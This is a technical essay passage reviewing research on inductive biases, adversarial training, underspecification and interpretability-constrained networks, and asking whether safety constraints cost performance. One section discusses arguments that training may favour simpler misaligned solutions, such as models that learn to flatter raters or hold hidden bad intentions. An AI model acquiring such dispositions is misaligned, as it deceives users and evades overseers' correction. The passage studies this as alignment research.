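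The theorem is consistent with Geiping and colleagues' experiment. The theorem proves that some problem exists on which full-batch descent does worse, whereas the experiment shows that it need not do worse on CIFAR-10. The theorem's construction also requires a network far larger than any real one, with more than 2ⁿ⁺⁵ weights for every update made. With 50,000 training examples, 2ⁿ⁺⁵ has about 15,000 digits.

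The remedies also differ. Amir and colleagues tested a penalty on the size of the weights, while Geiping and colleagues penalised the gradients of individual batches in a network with a non-convex loss. Even in the convex setting, full-batch descent succeeds if it takes enough small steps. But the theorem does rule out a general guarantee that a standard regulariser will make up for a lost bias. Whether a replacement works depends on the data and has to be tested.

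### How much of the bias the architecture supplies

If networks can generalise well without the noise in SGD, the useful bias must come largely from elsewhere, possibly from the architecture. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, argued that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, so almost any method that finds a good fit will tend to find a simple one.

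They tested this on a network small enough to study thoroughly, with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one computed. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all were equally likely. A curve that fits their counts closely implies that the most common function appears in about one draw in 89, and that probabilities range over some 39 orders of magnitude.

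All the frequent functions were simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm could describe their outputs briefly. A result from information theory had led the researchers to expect this. It says that, for maps of a suitable kind, the probability of an output x is at most

2^(−aK(x) + b)

where K(x) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. Each extra bit of description lowers the ceiling by a constant factor. The same network generalised badly when the researchers trained it on complex functions, so the bias helps only when the truth is simple. They found a similar link between probability and simplicity in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

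To extend their argument from random weights to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples roughly evenly from all the weight settings that fit the training data. Later researchers use the name "volume hypothesis" for the closely related idea that, among these settings, those that generalise well take up far more volume in weight space than those that don't. One can test this by replacing training with "guess and check", drawing weights at random until a draw fits the training data. If the resulting networks generalise as well as trained ones, the optimiser's own bias isn't needed to explain good generalisation.

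Several recent results support the hypothesis. Fan, Sandlund and Ko report in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) that solutions reached by training on deliberately wrong labels occupy much smaller volumes than ordinary ones. Such differences in volume grow very quickly with the number of weights. If one solution is twice as wide as another in each of N directions, its volume is 2ᴺ times as large. *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2026) estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test performance, in networks with up to a million weights, according to its 2025 preprint. Among the settings that fit the training data well, the most common kind generally did better on new data than the networks SGD found.

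Other results count against it. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that on very small training sets, making a network wider improved generalisation with SGD but not with guess and check. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved something similar for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network that has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. Guess and check gets worse as the model gets wider, until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the data, but it improves as the model gets deeper, and in one version of the problem it becomes perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. Large language models are both very wide and very deep, and the theorems don't show which effect would be stronger in them.

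Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the negative experiments had used very few training examples and the positive ones many more. Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as examples are added, so they estimated its results indirectly. They restricted every weight to two values and used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. The method moves randomly from network to network, favouring combinations it has visited less often, and some runs took nearly four weeks.

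With 30 training images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a typical network that fitted them all scored 28.5% on new digits, while gradient descent found one that scored 58.7%. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap fell from 30 points to 13.5. Gaps also shrank between 30 and 600 images for the other two architectures Pakman and colleagues tried, and on a second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, although one gap widened again between 300 and 600. They conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias dominates as the amount of data grows.

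That conclusion depends partly on the choice of measure, because gaps in accuracy tend to shrink as both methods approach 100%. On MNIST, the typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. The optimiser therefore still made a clear difference at 600 images, and these experiments can't show whether it would at 50,000.

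In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose found that common optimisers are more likely to reach some weight settings than others within a single valley of the loss, contrary to a strong version of the volume hypothesis. They still think that volume largely determines which valley training ends up in. They also suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, partly undo the architecture's preference for simple functions. This might explain why adaptive optimisers usually train faster than SGD but often produce models that generalise worse. If so, developers who choose Adam have already accepted a somewhat worse bias in exchange for speed.

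The most direct recent evidence for premise 1 comes from deliberately weakening the architecture's bias. In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) shifted networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, this weakened the preference for simple functions and made generalisation worse. That preference is harder to replace than the noise in SGD, so an intervention that disturbed it would deserve more suspicion.

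Even so, a weaker preference for simplicity is not always harmful. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work that traces this preference to the units used in most networks, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. These units work very well for image classification but are inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) starts from the observation that the preference may be more useful for some image tasks than for others. An intervention that weakened it could therefore improve generalisation on some tasks and worsen it on others.

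### Language models that see most text once

All the image experiments above trained networks on the same images many times, until they fit them almost perfectly. Geiping and colleagues' SGD run, for example, went through the same 50,000 images 300 times. Because the networks fit their training data so closely, two of them could do equally well in training and still score 29 points apart in testing. Language models are trained on most of their pretraining text about once, so their training loss also measures how well they generalise.

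Let w be the model's weights just before it trains on a new batch of text. Those weights depend only on earlier batches, so if the new batch is a fresh sample from the distribution D, the model's expected average loss on it equals L_D(w), the true loss on unseen data. Each point on the training curve is therefore also a test result. The expected training loss differs from L_D(w) only where the text contains duplicates or developers deliberately repeat some of it.

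Inductive biases still affect how many examples a model needs to learn a pattern, so a damaged bias slows its learning. For example, if an intervention meant that a model needed 25% more text to reach any given loss, then after 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) it would be as good as an unmodified model after 8 trillion. The developer could catch up by training for 25% longer, or use a scaling law to estimate how much performance the model would lose at a fixed budget. By contrast, more passes of plain SGD over the same images would have taught Liu and colleagues' 56% network almost nothing, because it already fitted all of them.

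The amount of extra text required may vary with scale. If the changed bias is soft, the extra text might shrink as a share of the total once there is enough evidence to outweigh the bias. If the intervention rules out something the model needs, the model's loss will level off too high, and the extra text required will grow without limit. A developer can't distinguish these cases from a comparison at one budget and would have to compare the two training curves at several points.

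Theory gives some reason to think that single-pass training is less fragile. In the convex problems that Amir and colleagues study, SGD that uses each of n examples once comes within roughly 1/√n of the best possible loss, however many weights there are. They also cite a proof that SGD's success in this setting doesn't depend on a preference for a particular kind of solution. Neural networks aren't convex, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, but these results show that fresh data can prevent overfitting without help from an inductive bias. The bias would then mainly affect how fast the model learns and which regularities it picks up.

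Bad starting points are probably less dangerous in language model pretraining too. SGD stayed at Damian and colleagues' 48% and 76% solutions because they fit the training data perfectly, which left no errors to learn from. Text is partly unpredictable, so a language model in pretraining always makes errors, and each new batch keeps changing its weights. A bad starting point would then mainly waste compute, although it could still lead training towards a worse region that it never leaves.

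The accuracy figures from small image classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how much a changed bias would hurt performance in pretraining. Geiping and colleagues' warning about untuned comparisons is more likely to apply to language models, because developers tune these models' settings just as carefully to suit their existing methods.

Fine-tuning resembles the image experiments more closely. Developers often train on a small set of examples several times and may fit them almost perfectly. Pakman and colleagues' results suggest that the optimiser's bias matters most when examples are few. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a model that can fit its training examples with only small changes to its weights will keep many of its initial properties. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, which is usually an advantage. But this also means that a safety intervention during pretraining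 could change how well the model learns from fine-tuning, even if its pretraining loss looked normal.

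## When an added constraint raises, lowers or does not affect test error

Test performance depends on inductive biases, but a safety intervention might replace a helpful bias with a better one, or change a bias that doesn't affect test performance. Under Premise 3, both outcomes are unlikely because a change made for safety will probably lose whatever made the old biases helpful. A problem with a single unknown number shows what determines whether this happens.

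### Estimating one number

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a number w from n measurements, each equal to w plus random noise with variance 10. The obvious estimate is the average of the measurements, ȳ, which has an expected squared error of 10/n. Now suppose the developer would also like the estimate to be close to some preferred value c, and therefore chooses the v that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − v)² + 10(v − c)²

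where the yᵢ are the measurements. The solution is a weighted average of the data and the preference:

v = (1 − s)ȳ + s·c, with s = 10/(n + 10)

The penalty has the same effect as ten extra measurements that all came out at exactly c. The expected squared error is now

(1 − s)²(10/n) + s²(w − c)²

The first term is the error due to noise, which the penalty always reduces. The second is the error from leaning towards c, which grows with the square of the distance between c and w. (The test loss on a fresh measurement is this total plus 10, for noise that no estimate can predict.)

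| Distance between c and w | Penalty, n = 10 | Penalty, n = 1,000 | Hard constraint v = c, any n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| √3 (about 1.7) | 1 | 0.0101 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.0107 | 9 |
| *No penalty* | *1* | *0.0100* | |

With ten measurements, the same penalty can cut the error to a quarter, leave it unchanged or multiply it by 2.5. The penalty lowers the error whenever (w − c)² is less than 2 + 10/n, so the preferred value c doesn't have to be exactly right. The formula doesn't depend on why the developer prefers c, so a value chosen for safety has the same effect on the error as the same value chosen for accuracy.

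With 1,000 measurements, even the worst penalty in the table has little effect. Averaging 936 measurements without a penalty would give the same error, 0.0107, so the penalty is equivalent to losing 64 measurements. The loss from this soft bias never exceeds 70 measurements, however many the developer collects, so it shrinks towards zero as a share of the data. The hard constraint v = c, by contrast, leaves an error of 9 at every sample size, about what a single measurement would give.

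Wilson describes the same pattern in neural networks. Molecules keep their properties when rotated, and one can either force a network to respect this symmetry (a hard constraint) or only encourage it to (a soft constraint). The soft constraint often did as well as the hard one when the symmetry held exactly, and did much better when the symmetry was only approximate or absent. This is a reason to be more wary of safety interventions that impose hard constraints, such as forcing most of a network's weights to be zero.

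A soft penalty becomes harmless as the data grow only if its weight stays fixed. If the weight is instead n, the number of measurements, then s is 0.5 at every sample size. With c at a distance of 1, the penalty halves the error from 1 to 0.5 when there are ten measurements, but raises it from 0.01 to 0.25 when there are 1,000. A constraint can therefore reduce error when data are scarce and increase it when they are plentiful.

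A constraint can also leave test error unchanged. Suppose the model has a second adjustable number, u, and outputs v + u·z, where z is an input that equals 0 in every training and test example. Fixing u at 0 then has no effect on test error. But if z equals 1 in some situation that arises only after release, the model's output there depends on u. Without the constraint, u would keep its random initial value, because no training example changes it.

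Premise 3 is thus a claim about which of these cases real safety interventions resemble.

### Adversarial training and its cost

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, in order to make a model misclassify it. The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer searches for the permitted alteration δ that most increases the loss on an example, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example. In place of the average loss L(x, y) over inputs x and labels y, training minimises the average of

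max L(x + δ, y), over all permitted δ

Adversarial training makes models much harder to fool, but usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy). It is probably the best-documented case of a safety measure that raises test error.

There are two main explanations, and only one involves inductive bias. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability 0.95. Each of 10,000 other features equals 0.03y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the average's relationship to the label, which reduces the accuracy of a model that relies on it to about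 0.1%. A model that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attacker.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this problem, any model with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − a is at most 19a accurate under attack. A model that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data would not change this, because the limit applies to every possible model. Robustness lowers clean accuracy in this problem because the two objectives conflict.

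Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, objected that people can easily classify the altered images, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use fragile features that people ignore. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) agrees with Raghunathan and colleagues. It concludes that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic, because images of different classes in standard test sets are so rarely close together that a model should be able to achieve both high accuracy and high robustness.

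Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training exposes a mismatch between the data and the training procedure's inductive bias. They illustrate it with a linear model that has three weights. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example has the input (0, 0, 1). This example determines the third weight but not the other two. If training is biased towards small weights, it sets both of those to 0.

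Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct label of 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1, and the smallest such weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. If the first two components of the input are uncorrelated and both have an average square of 1, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second component has an average square of 10 instead, the error rises from 1 to 2.75.

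An extra example with a correct label can therefore make the model worse. The preference for small weights gives the two directions equal importance, but errors in the second add ten times as much to the test error. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that when errors in all directions count equally, additional correct examples never raise the test error in this type of problem. They attribute the harm to the "wrong" inductive bias, which is close to the mechanism that premise 3 requires.

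Their remedy is to add a better bias through a method called robust self-training. The developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model adversarially on both the original labelled data and the newly labelled inputs. This keeps the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's on typical inputs. In the three-weight example, the same idea means choosing the weights that fit both labelled examples and whose predictions differ least from the ordinary model's. The first two weights are then 10/11 and 1/11, and the error falls to 0.09. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the method never does worse on clean inputs than ordinary training, and does equally well on altered ones.

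On CIFAR-10, using 500,000 unlabelled images and the usual limit on alterations (8/255 of the brightness range for each colour value), the method reduced the cost without removing it:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

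Adversarial training raised the error rate from 4.8% to 12.7%. Adding unlabelled images recovered more than half of the robust model's lost accuracy, but an ordinary model given the same images was still 4.6 points more accurate. When the permitted alterations were smaller, robust self-training gave higher accuracy on clean images than ordinary training did at every training set size. When the alterations were rotations and small shifts of the image, adversarial training alone raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%. Rotating a picture of a cat by 20 degrees doesn't change what it shows, so this constraint matches the data, like a preferred value c close to w.

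The two groups also found different effects of training-set size. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it when they were many. A penalty whose weight grows with the data behaves this way, and adversarial training resembles one because every new example comes with its own worst-case alteration. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and inferred that it might vanish with infinite data. Both findings may be right. Raghunathan and colleagues describe concurrent theoretical work in which the loss from training against weak attacks first grows and then disappears as data accumulate, while the loss from training against strong attacks persists.

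Robust image classifiers are still usually less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' average clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the benchmark. On ImageNet, where every architecture had an exact match, the gap was 8.5 points. The few robust models that beat their counterparts did so by at most 0.4 points. These figures are approximate because the ordinary models' accuracies come from published results rather than controlled retraining, and about half of the comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024.

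There has still been clear progress. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and scores 75.3% under a demanding set of attacks, though it is much larger than the network Raghunathan and colleagues used. Recent methods further reduce the loss of clean accuracy by limiting how far robust training moves a pretrained model. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) links the loss in models that handle both images and text to changes in their deep layers, and reports that a lighter form of adaptation largely avoids this loss. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies two models that identify where a photograph was taken. Ordinary adversarial training lowered their clean performance by 9.5 and 6.9 points within three passes over the data, whereas the anchored method lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4. The anchored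 method reached robust scores of 47.3 and 55.3 with a loss of just under 5 points of clean performance. Ordinary adversarial training eventually surpassed these scores, but only after clean performance had fallen by at least 13 points.

Researchers who train language models against attacks use a similar safeguard. The method in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) includes a term to preserve the model's ordinary usefulness. The paper checks this usefulness with general knowledge and science questions. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

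Premise 3 is therefore true of adversarial training as developers most often use it, and years of research have reduced the damage without eliminating it. But adversarial training is an unusually demanding constraint. It perturbs every training input in the most harmful direction that can be found, and the constraint doesn't weaken as training data increase. An intervention that affected only a small share of inputs, or whose effect could be outweighed by a fixed amount of data, would have less opportunity to raise test error.

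### Constraints that help

A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not in some other setting that matters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that diagnosed skin cancer partly from surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. A model that relies on such cues may have high average accuracy and still do unacceptably badly on particular groups of people (*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, 2026).

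Penalising reliance on the ink is a safety measure that can raise or lower test error, depending on the test. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information that isn't in the image, so a model that ignored it would make more mistakes on new photographs from the same clinics. Garrod's argument is about this ordinary kind of test. However, the model should make fewer mistakes on unmarked lesions, which is the result that matters to patients because those are the lesions a diagnostic tool would have to judge.

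Some cues appear in a small training set only by chance. Ignoring them improves ordinary test performance too, which may be part of why adversarial training helped Tsipras and colleagues' networks when they had few training examples.

Experiments on removing spurious cues have had mixed results. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) identifies which facial features a classifier responds to, then fine-tunes the classifier on corrected images. Accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at 99.7%, while accuracy on deliberately borderline images rose from 93.5% to 100%. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, increasing the share of training examples with misleading cues. Both models got better at examples with kinds of misleading cue they hadn't seen in training, but worse at examples without misleading cues. They may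 have learned to rely less on cues that are usually reliable, which would lower test performance in ordinary use.

Developers may not need a special penalty to make networks depend less on spurious cues. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that training with a larger learning rate has this effect and also makes networks easier to compress. Compressed networks are cheaper to run.

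Changing even the most valued bias, the preference for simple functions, can improve ordinary test performance when that bias suits the task badly. The preference is linked to the activation function, the rule each unit in a network applies to its input, which is usually ReLU. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a search procedure to design a replacement. Their function is a chain of straight segments through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusts the points to improve the network's performance on held-out data.

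The benefit depended on the task:

- **Image classification.** The search found almost nothing better. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant very similar to GeLU, which is already in wide use.
- **Predicting a number.** When the networks had to output the class of the same images as a number on a scale, the new functions clearly improved accuracy, and the better networks computed more complex functions.
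- **Tables of data.** On 16 datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. New activation functions closed the gap, mostly by allowing abrupt changes in output.
- **Algorithmic tasks.** On 22 problems such as addition that wraps around at a fixed number, a single function learned across all the tasks gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, against 19.9% for ReLU.

These results give evidence both for and against premise 3. They show that a standard bias can be far from the best one, so some changes could help. But Teney and colleagues also conclude that researchers arrived at ReLU by trial and error, largely on vision tasks, where it turned out to be close to optimal. That supports the reasoning behind premise 3, that most changes to a carefully tuned bias will make it worse. The search also selected for accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a change made for safety would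 happen to be an improvement. All the networks were small and simple. Teney and colleagues point out that language models also prefer simple functions, but suggest, without testing it, that the layer which turns words into numbers may make them more flexible.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

The constraint on u did not raise test error because the test data contained no information about u. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that perform equally well on the test data but behave differently on other data, and they argue that this is normal in modern machine learning.

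One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early data can be used to estimate only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give a rate of 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and less than 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

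They then looked for the same problem in real networks by repeating training and changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and other chance elements of a run. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones. The accuracy of a larger and more accurate model, pretrained on 300 million images, varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

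The most relevant experiment for safety used BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models had a test accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then gave them sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to someone named by profession. The grammar determined the answer, but a model might instead rely on how many women work in that profession. The correlation between a model's answers and real employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it had almost no relationship with the model's test accuracy. A developer could have picked one of the models that relied least on stereotypes and lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy.

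This directly answers premise 3, which relies on developers having already tuned their models' biases for test loss. Developers who select on test scores can't have optimised a property that doesn't affect those scores, so an intervention that changes only such a property doesn't undo any of that tuning. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers could build in the biases an application needs without necessarily losing test performance.

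Choosing a good model from a batch works only if there is a test for the property in question, and for something like hidden bad intentions there may be no reliable test. Selection is also limited to the models that training happens to produce. The least stereotyped BERT model still had a correlation of 0.26, and a penalty strong enough to bring that to zero might have affected accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases like the surgical ink, in which the most accurate model on ordinary test data is bound to use the wrong feature. In those cases the property does affect test scores, and the undesirable model scores better.

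### Whether simplicity favours capability over alignment

Training may favour one solution over another even when a safe and an unsafe solution get the same test scores. The bias towards simple functions, which seems to explain much of why networks generalise, might favour the unsafe one. If so, developers could have to weaken that bias even though performance depends on it, and premise 3 would be right after all.

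Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make this case using a theory of how much data it takes to overrule a preference for simplicity. They reason that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that complies with them on most training inputs may be simpler than a solution that truly captures them. Suppose that the aligned solution has a slightly lower loss, by an amount a per example, but is more complex, by an amount b on the theory's scale. After n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple, misaligned solution is approximately

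b · ln n − a · n

The second term grows faster, so the aligned solution is eventually preferred, once n/ln n exceeds b/a. If b is 100 and a is 0.001, this takes about 1.4 million examples. If a is 0.0001, because the two solutions differ only in rare cases, it takes about 17 million. If a is zero, the aligned solution is never preferred, and the preference for the simple solution keeps getting stronger.

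A broader version of the argument is that training rewards general ability more reliably than good values. Almost any task rewards general ability, so even a flawed training environment tends to make a model more capable. Far fewer environments reward good values. If human raters prefer flattery to honesty, for example, the solution with the lowest loss is one that flatters. External feedback also corrects capabilities after training, because code that contains a mistake fails to run. Nothing comparable corrects a model that has learned to value flattery, since it will judge its own values by those same values. On this view, a preference for simplicity helps capabilities to generalise but does little for alignment.

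Some evidence supports the underlying mechanism. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pairs of images, each a handwritten digit and a photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, the simpler of the two, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers in which training first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one that fitted the data better, as the theory predicts.

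In that second experiment, however, the simple solution generalised and the complex one had memorised its training data. The theory explains why training might favour a simple solution, but not why that solution would be the misaligned one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume this separately and support it with argument rather than measurement. The assumption may well be true in some settings. For instance, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes behaves badly more generally, perhaps because a general disposition is simpler than a narrow one. The theory also describes Bayesian inference, which weighs up all possible settings of the weights at once, and applies to gradient descent only by analogy.

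Even if misaligned solutions are usually simpler, developers may be able to avoid them without weakening the preference for simplicity. They can increase a in the formula by adding training examples on which the shortcut fails. Raising a from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduces the data required from 17 million examples to 1.4 million without changing b. If raters reward flattery, developers need better ratings, because flattery would still have the lowest loss under a weaker preference for simplicity.

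In the experiment with digits and photographs, changing the training data was more effective than changing the networks' inductive bias, though the comparison is rough. Teney and colleagues designed an activation function that shifted networks towards relying on the photograph, but these networks returned to relying mainly on the digit if they were trained for long enough. They also never became as accurate on photographs as networks whose training data made it clear that the photograph was what mattered.

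Better data can't help where nobody can produce the relevant examples, such as situations that arise only once a model has real power. In those cases, a is zero and the inductive bias determines how the model generalises. A narrow constraint like the one on u would still not reduce test performance, but developers would have to know which part of the model to constrain. Without that knowledge, they might instead weaken the preference for simplicity throughout the model, as in Garrod's example of avoiding mesa-optimisers. Premise 3 is most plausible for that kind of intervention.

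## Models trained to be interpretable

The most direct test of the argument is to train a network under a constraint that makes it easier for people to understand, then measure how much worse it performs or how much more compute it needs. Researchers have tried this in several ways since 2020, and the reported penalty ranges from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in compute. The results vary partly because some constraints affect much more of the network's computation than others.

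### Class selectivity and softmax linear units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used a simple idea of what makes an image classifier readable. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class than to the rest. Let μ_max be the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. Its selectivity is then

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

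Leavitt and Morcos added a class selectivity term to the training loss, which could push units either towards or away from responding to single classes. A unit whose activation averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity score of 0.5.

Training units to respond more selectively to single classes lowered test accuracy in every network and dataset tested. Training them to be less selective raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet by over 2%. Reducing the selectivity of a ResNet-20 by a factor of 2.5 did not affect its accuracy on CIFAR-10. Premise 3 is therefore true of this constraint, since the bias that made units easier to label hurt performance on the task. But class selectivity is a narrow measure of readability. A unit that detects wheels is easy to understand even though it responds to both cars and lorries, and a network that gave up such units would lose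 features that several classes share.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic changed the activation function of language models in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). The usual function acts on each unit separately. Theirs makes the units in a layer compete, by multiplying each input xᵢ by its share of a total:

outputᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

With four units, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a single strong signal passes almost unchanged. The inputs (1, −1, 1, −1) become about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), so a pattern spread over several units shrinks. This favours networks that use one unit for each concept.

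On its own, the new function made the models worse. The researchers then added a normalisation step after it, which subtracts the layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The models then performed about as well as ordinary ones, and more of their neurons still seemed interpretable. But normalisation also turns the shrunken pattern in the example back into exactly (1, −1, 1, −1), so the network could again use patterns spread over many units. The researchers suspected that their design made some features easier to read by hiding others. Performance may have recovered partly because normalisation undid some of the constraint.

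### Transformers with nearly all weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI imposed a much stronger constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. The positions in the list are called channels. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron connects to all the channels, and a single concept is usually spread over many neurons and channels. Limiting each neuron to a few channels leaves fewer ways to spread a concept out.

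The training procedure repeats three steps:

1. Update all the weights in the ordinary way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights that are largest in magnitude and set the rest to zero.
3. Lower the number to keep slightly, until it reaches its target about halfway through training.

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A weight that has been zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough, so training still determines which connections remain, but the limit on how many can remain is a hard bias. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty on the number of nonzero weights, but in a small language-modelling test it gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

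To measure whether the models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One was to decide whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do it. The search switched individual nodes (neurons and channels) on or off to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Switched-off nodes were frozen at their average activation. The final measure was the number of non-zero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

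The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes one signal for whether a token contains an opening quotation mark and another for whether that mark is single or double. A later attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The model then outputs the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long nested list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

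Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. With the same total number of weights, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. With the same number of non-zero weights, making a model wider gave smaller circuits and a lower pretraining loss, because each neuron had fewer connections and training had more possible connections to choose from. Larger models can therefore offer a better combination of capability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

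### Where the extra compute goes

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about this work, one of the researchers calls this "a terrible cost". The post also describes having to pretrain a special model as a downside, which the researchers accept because the circuits are so clean.

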